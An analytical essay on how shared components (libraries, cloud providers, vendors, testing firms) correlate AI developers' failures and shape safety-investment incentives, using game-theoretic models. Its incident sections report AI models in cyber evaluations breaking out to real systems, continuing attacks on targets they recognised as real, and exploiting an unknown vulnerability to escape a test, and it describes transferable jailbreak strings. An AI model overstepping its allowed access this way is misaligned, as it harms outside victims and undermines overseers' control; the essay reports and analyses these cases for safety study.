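# Safety investment by AI developers when their failures are correlated through shared components

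## The question and the game theory it needs

AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models (often called labs), share many components, such as base models, software libraries, cloud services, data vendors and testing firms. A fault in one of these can make several developers fail at once. Each developer decides how much to spend on preventing failures, and its spending can protect the others. Whether sharing components leads developers to spend more or less depends on their incentives. The usual tool for analyzing these is game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

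Suppose three labs use the same open-source library. A hidden fault in it would cost each lab an expected $4 million, and an audit that would find the fault costs $6 million. The labs' combined expected loss is $12 million, so the audit is worth buying for the group. But no lab would buy it alone, because it would spend $6 million to save $4 million, and each lab would most like one of the other two to pay. These numbers, like those in the tables below, are illustrative, not estimates.

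Every lab seems to have a reason to invest, because the fault will strike all three and no lab can hope that it will harm only a rival. But the audit also protects all three, whoever pays for it, so a lab that waits may get the protection for free.

Researchers have not settled which intuition is right, or when. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question how shared safety infrastructure changes firms' incentives to invest in risky capabilities. No published evolutionary model seems to cover developers whose failures are correlated through a shared component, though related models exist for races between developers and for groups that face a common loss.

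### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

Safety investment is anything a developer gives up to make failures rarer or milder, such as money, staff time, computing power or an earlier release. It may also affect others. Economists call a harm or benefit to others an externality when the decision-maker doesn't take it into account. If one lab audits the shared library, the other two benefit, which is a positive externality. A failure at one lab that frightens away every lab's customers is a negative externality.

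The audit also comes close to being a public good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists eight features of public goods that different authors emphasise, and two matter most for the labs. A good is nonexcludable if nobody can keep others from enjoying it without excessive cost, and nonrival if one user's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. A published fix to an open-source library has both properties. If the auditors instead send their findings only to labs that pay, the audit becomes a "club good", which is excludable but still nonrival. How a fix reaches its users therefore partly determines a lab's incentive to pay.

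Free-riding means leaving others to pay for protection from which one benefits. The encyclopedia entry gives three conditions that encourage it. The benefit to each member of a group depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member's own contribution costs more than it returns to that member; and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. The three labs meet the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, because in a group of three a single refusal may well sink the project. David Hume saw this in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, he wrote, since each knows that his own failure ends the work, whereas a thousand people would each look for a pretext to leave the trouble to the rest. The leading AI labs are much nearer in number to Hume's two than to his thousand, which is some reason to doubt that they must end up in the worst case. (In the worst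 case, incidentally, nobody is free-riding. If no lab pays, there is no audit to ride on.)

### Two games in numbers

In a two-lab version of the case, each lab decides whether to spend $3 million on its half of the audit. Suppose first that every completed half saves each lab $2 million. In each cell of the table, the first number is lab A's net gain in millions of dollars and the second is lab B's.

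| Prisoner's dilemma | B audits | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A audits** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B audits, A gets 1 by auditing and 2 by not auditing. If B does not audit, A gets −1 by auditing and 0 by not auditing. So A does better by not auditing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this game is for neither lab to audit, even though both labs would prefer that both audit. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

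If instead an attacker needs only one way in, half an audit is worth nothing, but a complete audit still saves each lab $4 million.

| Coordination game | B audits | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A audits** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This coordination game has two Nash equilibria, one where both labs audit and one where neither does. A is no longer tempted to free-ride when B audits, because auditing its own half then gains A 4 and costs it 3. Doubt about each other can still keep the labs from the better equilibrium, since a lab that audits alone loses 3. The two tables differ only in the value of a half-finished audit, but this changes the remedy. A believable promise from B is enough in the coordination game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where A gains by not auditing even when it is certain that B will keep its word.

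Free-riding also doesn't require a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the fault would cost each lab $8 million and either lab could commission the whole audit for $6 million. Each lab would now rather pay for the audit than go without it, but would still prefer that the other pay, so they may both wait.

### Populations that imitate

The argument so far assumes that labs calculate their best choice. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that this assumption quickly becomes implausible, because A thinks about B, who is thinking about A, and so on without end. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s to explain animal behaviour, doesn't need players to calculate. Payoffs stand for reproductive success, so strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring and spread. In the cultural version of the theory,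 strategies spread because players copy others who are doing better.

The standard equation for this is the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of a large population that plays some strategy, then

dx/dt = x × (payoff of that strategy − average payoff in the population).

In the replicator equation, a strategy that earns more than average becomes more common, at a speed proportional to its advantage. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the equation follows from a simple rule of behaviour. Each player picks another at random, compares payoffs, and if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

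In the equation, x is the share of labs that audit, and labs meet in random pairs. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table give dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture, so auditing dies out unless every lab audits at the start. Those in the coordination game table give dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 3), so auditing spreads to all labs if more than three quarters of them audit at the start and disappears if fewer do. A population can therefore remain in the bad equilibrium only because it started there. Raising the share of labs that audit above three quarters would move the population to the good equilibrium, where it would stay as long as the payoffs hold. In the $8 million case, the dynamics settle on a mixture in which a quarter of the labs audit. The library then goes unexamined in 9 out of 16 random pairings, even though every lab would have found the audit worth buying if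 it were alone.

Of two strategies, the risk-dominant one earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either. Against such an opponent, auditing in the coordination game earns (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, and not auditing earns 0. Not auditing is therefore risk-dominant, although both labs earn more in the equilibrium where both audit. In general, if a lab's half of the audit costs c and the complete audit saves it V, the threshold is c/V, and auditing becomes risk-dominant once c falls below half of V. A subsidy that cut the cost of each half from $3 million to $1 million would lower the threshold from three quarters to one quarter. Auditing would then be risk-dominant, even though a lab that audited alone would still lose $1 million.

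The replicator dynamics describe a very large population, in which chance effects average out. For smaller populations, modellers usually let one player at a time copy another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)), where the difference is the other player's payoff minus its own and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 the probability is 1/2 whatever the payoffs, while at high β a player almost always copies someone who earns more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this rule to AI developers racing for a prize. The developers in its model also occasionally try a strategy at random, because imitation alone could not change the population once everyone used the same strategy.

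The relevant quantity is then the fixation probability, the chance that a single player with a new strategy ends up converting everyone else. In a population of five labs that play the coordination game with β = 0.1, a single lab that starts auditing when no others do converts the other four with probability 0.13. A single lab that stops auditing when all the others audit converts them with probability 0.24. Under pure chance, either probability would be 0.2. If new strategies appear rarely, the population spends about 35% of its time with everyone auditing and 65% with nobody auditing. Risk dominance still indicates which conversion is more likely, but it does not determine the outcome when the group is small and selection is weak.

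### Why labs might fit the theory, and where they do not

Imitation is a reasonable first model of firms that cannot work out the best level of safety spending but can see which rivals are prospering. A lab knows little about the probability of a disaster but a good deal about who released a model early and won customers. If several successful rivals have cut a test from their release process, the lab can take that as a reason to cut it too, without any game-theoretic calculation.

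The theory leaves out foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) objects to imitation as a learning rule because a strategy may earn well only under the population's current make-up, and because a strategy that nobody uses can never be copied. Real labs have lawyers, boards and safety researchers who argue about events that have not happened yet, and a lab can start auditing without seeing anyone else profit from it. Labs also respond to particular rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's unsafe move in the previous round strongly predicted a player's own unsafe move, while the level of disaster risk had no statistically clear effect. That looks more like retaliation, or fear of falling behind, than copying whoever earns most.

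A further difficulty is that there are only a handful of frontier labs. By contrast, *Evolutionary game theory* (Han 2023) describes simulations with 100 development teams, and *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni 2021) uses a population of 100 researchers deciding whether to follow ethical norms. In a group as small as the frontier labs, one chief executive's decision determines what a large share of the population does, and the labs can talk to each other directly.

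The models are still useful, but these limitations restrict what their output means. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares an evolutionary model's predictions with how language models played the same race game. The evolutionary model predicted unsafe play 99.2% of the time at low risk, 98.0% at medium risk and 1.9% at high risk. A model from the Qwen family, playing a version with a story about technology, never chose the unsafe option at any risk level. The paper does not treat this as a refutation, because the evolutionary figures describe how often a strategy appears in a population under selection, while the experiment sampled single decisions. For companies, too, evolutionary results are best read as describing the direction and strength of competitive pressure, which a particular lab may resist.

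### Independent and correlated failures

Suppose two labs each fail with probability 0.1 in a given year. If the failures are independent, knowing that one lab has failed does not change the probability that the other fails, and both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the labs fail together or not at all, and both fail with probability 0.1.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a fault in the shared library causes both labs to fail with probability 0.05, and each lab also has enough faults of its own that its total risk is still 0.1.

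| | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.810 |
| Half of the risk shared | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.853 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |

Sharing half of the risk makes a double failure about five times as likely. Neither lab becomes less safe, since each fails with probability 0.1 in every row and the expected number of failures is always 0.2. A lab could not tell from its own record alone which row it was in. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect the lower rows to become more relevant, because many AI agents will probably run on a few similar models and so have the same weaknesses.

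Correlation also weakens learning by imitation. If ten labs each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year and their failures are independent, at least one fails in about 65% of years, and the others can see what it neglected. If one common fault causes all the failures, 90% of years pass without a failure, and the labs that skipped the audit come out ahead by the money they saved. In the other 10%, every lab fails, including those that were careful about everything else, so there is no surviving rival to copy.

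## What AI developers share, and how it has failed

Besides software libraries, AI developers share chip suppliers and cloud providers. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every large developer. Google and Amazon design their own chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes those as well as Nvidia's. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon, which was already Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI had long depended on.

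In 2020, OpenAI standardised on PyTorch, a software library that Meta's researchers created for training neural networks. Competitors also share data vendors. Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled training data, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta until Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and the other two began to pull back. Frontier labs mostly train their own base models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular uses, so shared base models matter more for other developers and for smaller products. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six small reasoning models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

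Developers also share safety methods, though this is less obvious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. If the method has a weakness, models that different companies trained separately may all have it. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues optimised strings of text against open models until the models complied with requests they would normally refuse. The strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and much less often on Claude. Those models are long out of date. One of the open models had also been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may partly explain why the strings worked on other models.

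A cloud outage is a common-cause failure, in which one shared component fails and the systems that depend on it fail too. In a look-alike failure, separate systems make the same error because their developers built them in similar ways.

### A network outage and a breached vendor

On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Cloudflare traced the outage to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file its software used to recognise bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, and the software crashed across the network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

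Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have found this fault by inspecting its own systems. Either could have kept a second route to its users, but that would have protected only its own service. The outage is good evidence that one mistake can affect several labs at once. It is weaker evidence about dangerous failures, since the models became unavailable but did nothing harmful.

In March and April 2026, an attack affected two shared components, first a software library and then a data vendor. Attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets programmers call many companies' models through one interface. One of the firms affected was Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training data and had several leading labs as customers. Mercor confirmed a breach, and Meta suspended its work with the company. The attackers' claims about what they took are less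 reliable because they have reason to exaggerate. A theft from a vendor also does not show that anyone broke into a lab or tampered with a model.

A lab could have avoided LiteLLM and still been exposed through Mercor, so an audit of its own software would not have been enough. Meta's suspension limited Meta's exposure from then on, but did not repair the library or help Mercor's other customers.

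### One testing firm, four developers

The best-documented common-cause failure so far began at Irregular, a company that labs pay to test their models for security risks before release. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of the model's usual safeguards for these tests to learn what it could do without them. This is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems.

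Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that the machines in Irregular's test environment were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that neither had known about it.

Anthropic's discovery began with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It went through 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six in which the model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so there were three incidents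 and three victims. In one incident, a malicious package that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model had exploited a real website because the fictional target of an exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. Meta was next. Its statement, as The News carried it, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of its models internet access. (The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, has the company confirming a press report on 6 August.)

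Google's involvement became public only on 18 September, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during the same tests, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, and Irregular said it had told the affected developers in late July. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not announced the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, since Gemini stopped in each case before doing further damage. That may describe Gemini fairly, but a fault in a shared test environment also matters to the tester's other customers and to labs deciding whether to hire it.

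### One issue or many incidents?

Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all "refer to the same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario, and were not materially separate incidents. Its engineers had picked a company name they believed was fictional. The name matched a real domain, and models from several developers mistook that domain for part of the exercise.

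Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this account in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He argued that a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident. He also pointed out that Irregular had given three explanations for the name: human oversight, the domain being little known, and something that can happen when somebody registers a domain after the test is written. These explanations call for different remedies, and re-checking names before each run would directly address only the last.

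Anthropic's account supports Woodward on the main point. Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so the coincidence of names cannot explain them all. The open internet connection was common to all three. "One issue" reasonably describes that connection, but not everything that followed from it.

The connection also affected exercises over a longer period than the first disclosures suggested. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an exercise by the same partner. The automated search in July had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

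Nobody outside Irregular can say how strongly its customers' failures were correlated. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined to say whether other clients had been affected, and the company's later account gave no total. Estimating the correlation requires knowing how many developers used the faulty environment without any incident. Four affected developers out of four would suggest a stronger correlation than four out of twenty. Customers may not know whether they used the faulty environment themselves. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a testing firm could tell a customer, months later, which of the customer's runs had passed through a faulty configuration.

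Irregular reported that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a lab that ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a lab that ran 30,000 would have a 95% chance. A reviewer who read 300 randomly chosen transcripts would have only a 3% chance of finding an incident. So a fault that almost never causes an incident in a single run can still affect several large customers, and each of them can review hundreds of transcripts without finding it.

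### The same opening, different models

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, distinguishes problems with models from problems with managing a supplier, which matters for where a lab should spend its money. Four labs independently losing control of four models would be the first kind of problem, while one misconfigured environment would be the second. Irregular leaned towards the supplier explanation, writing that the real domain was so poorly protected that most frontier models could easily exploit it, and that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model.

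Anthropic also leaned toward that view in July, when it called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. In September it changed its mind and decided that its models had interpreted the evidence in whichever way allowed them to continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

The models also responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran parts of that transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. In a simulated version of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models,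 Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The newer models always correctly described their environment as simulated before acting harmfully, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. Still, if the difference is even roughly right, a lab's spending on its own models keeps much of its value when a shared component fails. Irregular's mistake gave every model the same opportunity, and the damage that followed depended partly on how each developer had trained its model.

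### Who checked, and for whom

The order of events suggests that Anthropic's review helped its rivals. Irregular wrote that it disabled the affected evaluation and went through its logs after working with one of its customers on the issue. It informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and told the other affected developers at about the same time. Anthropic also urged other labs to do similar reviews. If Anthropic had not shared its findings, the other labs might have gone on testing models in the same environment.

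This does not refute the prisoner's dilemma prediction, though it looks more generous than predicted. Once OpenAI's breach had become public, Anthropic had a strong reason to search its own transcripts, since the next victim to come forward might have been one of Anthropic's. The search took most of the effort, and a lab could want to do it out of self-interest. Telling Irregular about the fault then took little more.

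The record before July is worse and harder to interpret. Anthropic listed several precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, such as testing every route to the internet before an exercise and monitoring the logs during it. Perhaps each company relied on the other to do this, or each lab assumed that another customer had already checked, which would be free-riding. But an outsider couldn't distinguish that from a simple mistake. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

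The disclosures don't show whether sharing a tester reduced what a lab spent on checking Irregular's environments, because none of them gives that amount. We would also need to know what the same lab would have spent on a tester of its own. An incident shows that the precautions were insufficient on one occasion, but not how large they were or why the lab chose them.

The repairs also have a drawback that customers share. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests. This removes the danger for all its customers, but Irregular says some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If it is right, every customer now gets a somewhat worse measurement of what its models can do. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber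 safeguards, one of several changes that affect contracts and disclosure.

### Incidents that did not come from Irregular

Press reports often grouped the Hugging Face breach with the Irregular cases, but it had a different origin. ComplexDiscovery traces it to OpenAI's own test environment, ExploitGym, and notes that Irregular was not involved. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas in the Irregular tests the way out was already open. No other developer's models were running in ExploitGym, so the fault could not have affected several labs as Irregular's did.

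The failure could still have harmed other developers. Hugging Face is itself a shared component, and serious damage there might have affected everyone who stores or downloads models on it. When one developer's failure harms developers that did not fail, the harm is a spillover, and it can occur even when failures are independent. Spillovers can also affect reputation. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, told Osmonbekov that the summer's incidents had eroded trust in frontier models, a category that includes the models of labs that had no incidents.

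A third set of incidents came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models from several labs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* stressed that the institute had given the models internet access on purpose. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. In one event, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public view. The institute reported no resulting harm. However, a table of independent, half-shared and fully shared risks does not cover cases like this one, in which one lab's failure directly enabled another's.

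### Models that make the same mistakes

Irregular's tests may also have produced a look-alike failure. Every model had an internet connection, but none had instructions to attack a real company. Models from different developers nonetheless made the same wrong inference about the same domain. Whether this is surprising depends on how often separately trained models make the same mistakes in general.

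*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. It compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

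Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A lab that uses one model to check another may therefore get less protection than it would from a checker that makes different mistakes.

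Work from 2026 supports this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from three companies correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. In a study of simulated markets from September 2026, models' capability predicted correlated errors better than having the same provider did. If that holds more widely, buying models from different companies gives a customer less diversity than it seems to, and errors may become more correlated as models improve.

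Correlations as large as those in the forecasting figures can arise without any similarity in how models reason. Suppose each event has a true probability of either 30% or 70%, and two forecasters each miss it by 20 percentage points, randomly and independently too high or too low. Their errors, measured as the forecast minus what actually happened (1 or 0), still correlate at 0.84. Most of each error comes from the outcome, which is the same for both forecasters and could not have been known by either. Unless a calculation removes this part, a correlation of about 0.8 is weak evidence that the models share a flaw.

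Errors in a test's answer key can also make models' failures look correlated. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, up to half of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90% may be errors in the key. Two excellent models that answer those questions correctly would both be marked wrong. This could partly explain why errors are more correlated among more accurate models, but it cannot easily explain why models from the same provider resemble each other more.

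Models that agree on a wrong answer also do not necessarily fail dangerously at the same time. Two models that choose the same wrong date for a battle may still respond differently on finding that a supposedly simulated company is real, as Anthropic's own models did.

A high correlation also does not mean that developers have neglected safety. In the earlier example, where two labs share half of their risk, their failures correlate at about 0.47. If both labs spend heavily and remove every fault of their own, only the shared fault remains. Each lab then fails with probability 0.05, half as often as before, but the correlation rises to 1.

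## Kinds of correlated failure, and when correlation changes an incentive

The strength of the correlation between labs' failures is a weak predictor of how much a lab will spend on safety, since even careful labs can have highly correlated failures. A lab's incentive depends on whom a repair would protect, and on what the lab gains or loses when its rival fails too.

### Whom a repair protects

Common-cause failures, look-alike failures and spillovers differ in whom a single repair protects. In a common-cause failure, repairing the shared component protects every lab that uses it. In a look-alike failure, each lab has its own fault, so a repair protects only the lab that makes it, although others can copy the repair if they hear of it. A lab exposed to a spillover has nothing of its own to repair and becomes safer only if the other lab becomes safer. Spillovers correlate the labs' losses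 rather than their failures, but they also affect incentives.

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" more broadly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies it when several redundant components fail from a shared cause, and its *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) includes a common design or maintenance routine among those causes. Most look-alike failures would therefore qualify. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, concludes that no standard definition exists. The narrower meaning suits AI developers better because labs are separate companies, so it matters whether one of them can repair the fault for the rest. In a power plant, one company owns all the pumps and mainly needs to know whether the spare will work.

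### Hard cases

Suppose two labs each leave a database open to the internet by mistake. If one lab's mistake is no evidence about the other's, the failures are independent. If engineers at both labs followed the same popular tutorial, this is a look-alike failure. The tutorial is a common cause in the engineering sense, but correcting it now would not close either database. The two faults needn't be identical. In one of the NRC's examples, poor control of procedures leads to a wrongly set switch on one valve and could just as easily lead to badly installed packing on another.

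Training can turn a shared fault into a look-alike one. If a website contains a false claim, its owner can correct it for every lab that has yet to collect the data. After the labs have trained on it, each has the error in its own model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests overlapping training data as one explanation for the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 it reported on forecasting questions, along with similar use of human feedback and similar architectures.

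Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which kind of correlated failure they are seeing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Similar methods alone seem unlikely to produce such close agreement, so the models may have a common origin, but that is only my guess. Weaker patterns can come from the test itself. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for particular answer letters. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question, and it depended mostly on one small model.

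A public backlash after one lab's accident is a spillover, however severe, because the other labs' systems did not fail. But if the accident leads a regulator to inspect a second lab and find that the same flaw has already caused harm there, the second lab has failed too. The public may suspect shared flaws before anyone finds them, so look-alike failures are one reason for spillovers.

If a breach at a vendor exposes only one of its client labs, there is no correlated failure, but the risk was still a common-cause risk because the same breach could have exposed the others. Similarly, when a maintenance problem disables one emergency generator at a nuclear plant and the others pass their tests, NRC analysts do not treat the passed tests as proof that the others were never at greater risk. The vendor's other clients should therefore check their own exposure, even if the breach has brought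 them some of the exposed lab's customers.

### When correlation changes nothing

Suppose a lab loses L if it fails and nothing otherwise, whatever happens to its rival. Let p be the probability that it fails and j the probability that both labs fail. The lab fails alone with probability p − j, so its expected loss is

(p − j)L + jL = pL.

The joint probability of failure cancels out of a lab's expected loss. With p = 0.1 and L = 100, the expected loss is 10 whether the labs' failures are independent, half shared or perfectly correlated. Cutting p by 0.05 lowers that loss by 5 in every case.

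This proof holds for cautious labs too, although it is usually stated for a risk-neutral lab, which cares only about its average loss. The lab loses 100 with probability 0.1 in all three cases, so even a cautious lab has no reason to distinguish among them. An insurer that covered both labs would care about the difference, because its chance of paying out 200 in one year rises from 1% to 10% if their failures always coincide. The three labs that waited for each other to buy a $6 million audit did so because the audit would protect all of them, not because their failures would coincide.

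The result takes p as given, but correlation among a lab's own safeguards can change p. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where an accident happens only if all ten fail. The probability of an accident is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if the techniques always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions.

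L also includes only the lab's own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. This weaker incentive lowers spending whether or not failures are correlated.

### Three ways to cut the same risk

Correlation can change a lab's incentive to invest in safety when its loss depends on whether other labs fail too. Suppose a lab that fails alone also loses customers worth M to its rival. If both fail, neither gains customers, but each pays an industry-wide penalty B, perhaps through costly new rules. Each lab's loss also falls by F, because the two share the blame or regulators are lenient. The lab's losses are then as follows.

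| | Rival does not fail | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab does not fail** | 0 | −M (a gain) |
| **Lab fails** | L + M | L + B − F |

If q is the rival's probability of failing, the lab's expected loss is pL + (p − q)M + j(B − F). For given p and q, more correlation raises the expected loss if B exceeds F and lowers it if F exceeds B. M doesn't affect this, because a higher j reduces the lab's chance of losing customers and its chance of gaining them by the same amount.

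M does affect which repair the lab prefers. Let L = 100 and M = 60, and suppose the lab can cut its own probability of failing by 0.05 in any of three ways. It can take private care, removing faults that would have made it fail alone, and save L + M for each failure avoided. It can escape the shared fault while its rival stays exposed, for example by patching only its own copy of a library. Some joint failures then become failures of the rival alone, and each time this happens the lab saves L + B − F and gains M. Or it can repair the fault for both labs, which saves L + B − F for each failure avoided but brings no new customers.

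| Value to the lab of a cut of 0.05 | Private care | Escaping the shared fault | Repairing it for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0, F = 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| B = 80, F = 0 | 8 | 12 | 9 |

If all three cost the same, repairing the fault for both labs beats private care only if B − F exceeds M. In the first row it doesn't, so the lab neglects the shared component even though repairing it would protect both labs. In the second row, fear of a joint failure makes the shared repair better than private care.

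In either row, escaping the fault alone is worth 3 more to a lab than repairing it for both, which is M times the cut in probability. This gives a lab that has patched its own copy a reason to withhold the fix, because publishing it would lose the lab 3 even if publication were free. The size of M therefore matters, as does the assumption that B follows only a joint failure.

### Do customers leave?

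Banks also profit from a rival's failure in the model of *Last bank standing* (2002). Solvent banks take over failed ones and earn more in the less crowded market, which gives each bank an extra reason to stay solvent. M plays the same role for the labs by rewarding private care, but it also discourages them from helping a rival.

Aviation offers evidence on whether customers switch to competitors after a safety failure. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) studied how crashes affected the share prices of other airlines. If passengers switch, the crashed airline's closest competitors should gain most. The prices supported this, but also showed a spillover that hurt the other airlines. After eight incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024, Boeing's share price fell while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose.

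The evidence from passenger numbers is less clear. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* examined fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997. It found that after a large carrier's crash, passengers did not switch to other large carriers, and small carriers lost passengers. Investors may have expected more switching than occurred, or the two studies may have captured different crashes. Either way, M can be close to zero even when the failure is public and rivals sell nearly the same product.

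For AI labs, M could be larger, since libraries such as LiteLLM make it fairly easy for programmers to switch between companies' models. But customers will switch only if they learn of the failure and have a better alternative. The Irregular incidents are a poor test of this because they involved four labs, so anyone leaving one would have found three of the main alternatives affected too.

### Does one firm's accident hurt the others?

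Accidents in other industries often hurt innocent firms. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied 92 accidents in the US chemical industry. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% in the years after Bhopal, then became negligible after the industry introduced a safety code, Responsible Care, at the end of the 1980s. Firms that had accidents lost about 1.0% on average over the whole period, so for a few years innocent firms seem to have lost about as much as the firms that had the accidents usually did.

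The 1.1% comes from fairly few accidents, since only about a sixth of the observations fall between Bhopal and the code. It may also understate the backlash, because an innocent firm's share price reflects any customers it gains as well as the harm it suffers. One earlier study that Barnett and King cite found that General Motors lost more than the recalling firm when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the head of the US industry's new safety institute said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

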